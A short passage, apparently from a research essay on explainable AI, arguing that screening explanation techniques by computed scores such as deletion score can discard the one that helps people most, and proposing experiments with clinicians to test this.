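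A cheaper approach is to check whether a procedure would have kept the most useful explanation in past experiments that measured both computed scores and people's performance. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, for example, keeping only the technique with the best deletion score would have eliminated the one that helped participants most. That was a single experiment with lay participants, so it can't show whether screening works for doctors. A few dozen experiments with clinicians could show how often screening discards the best explanation and how many techniques a developer should keep for the user study.
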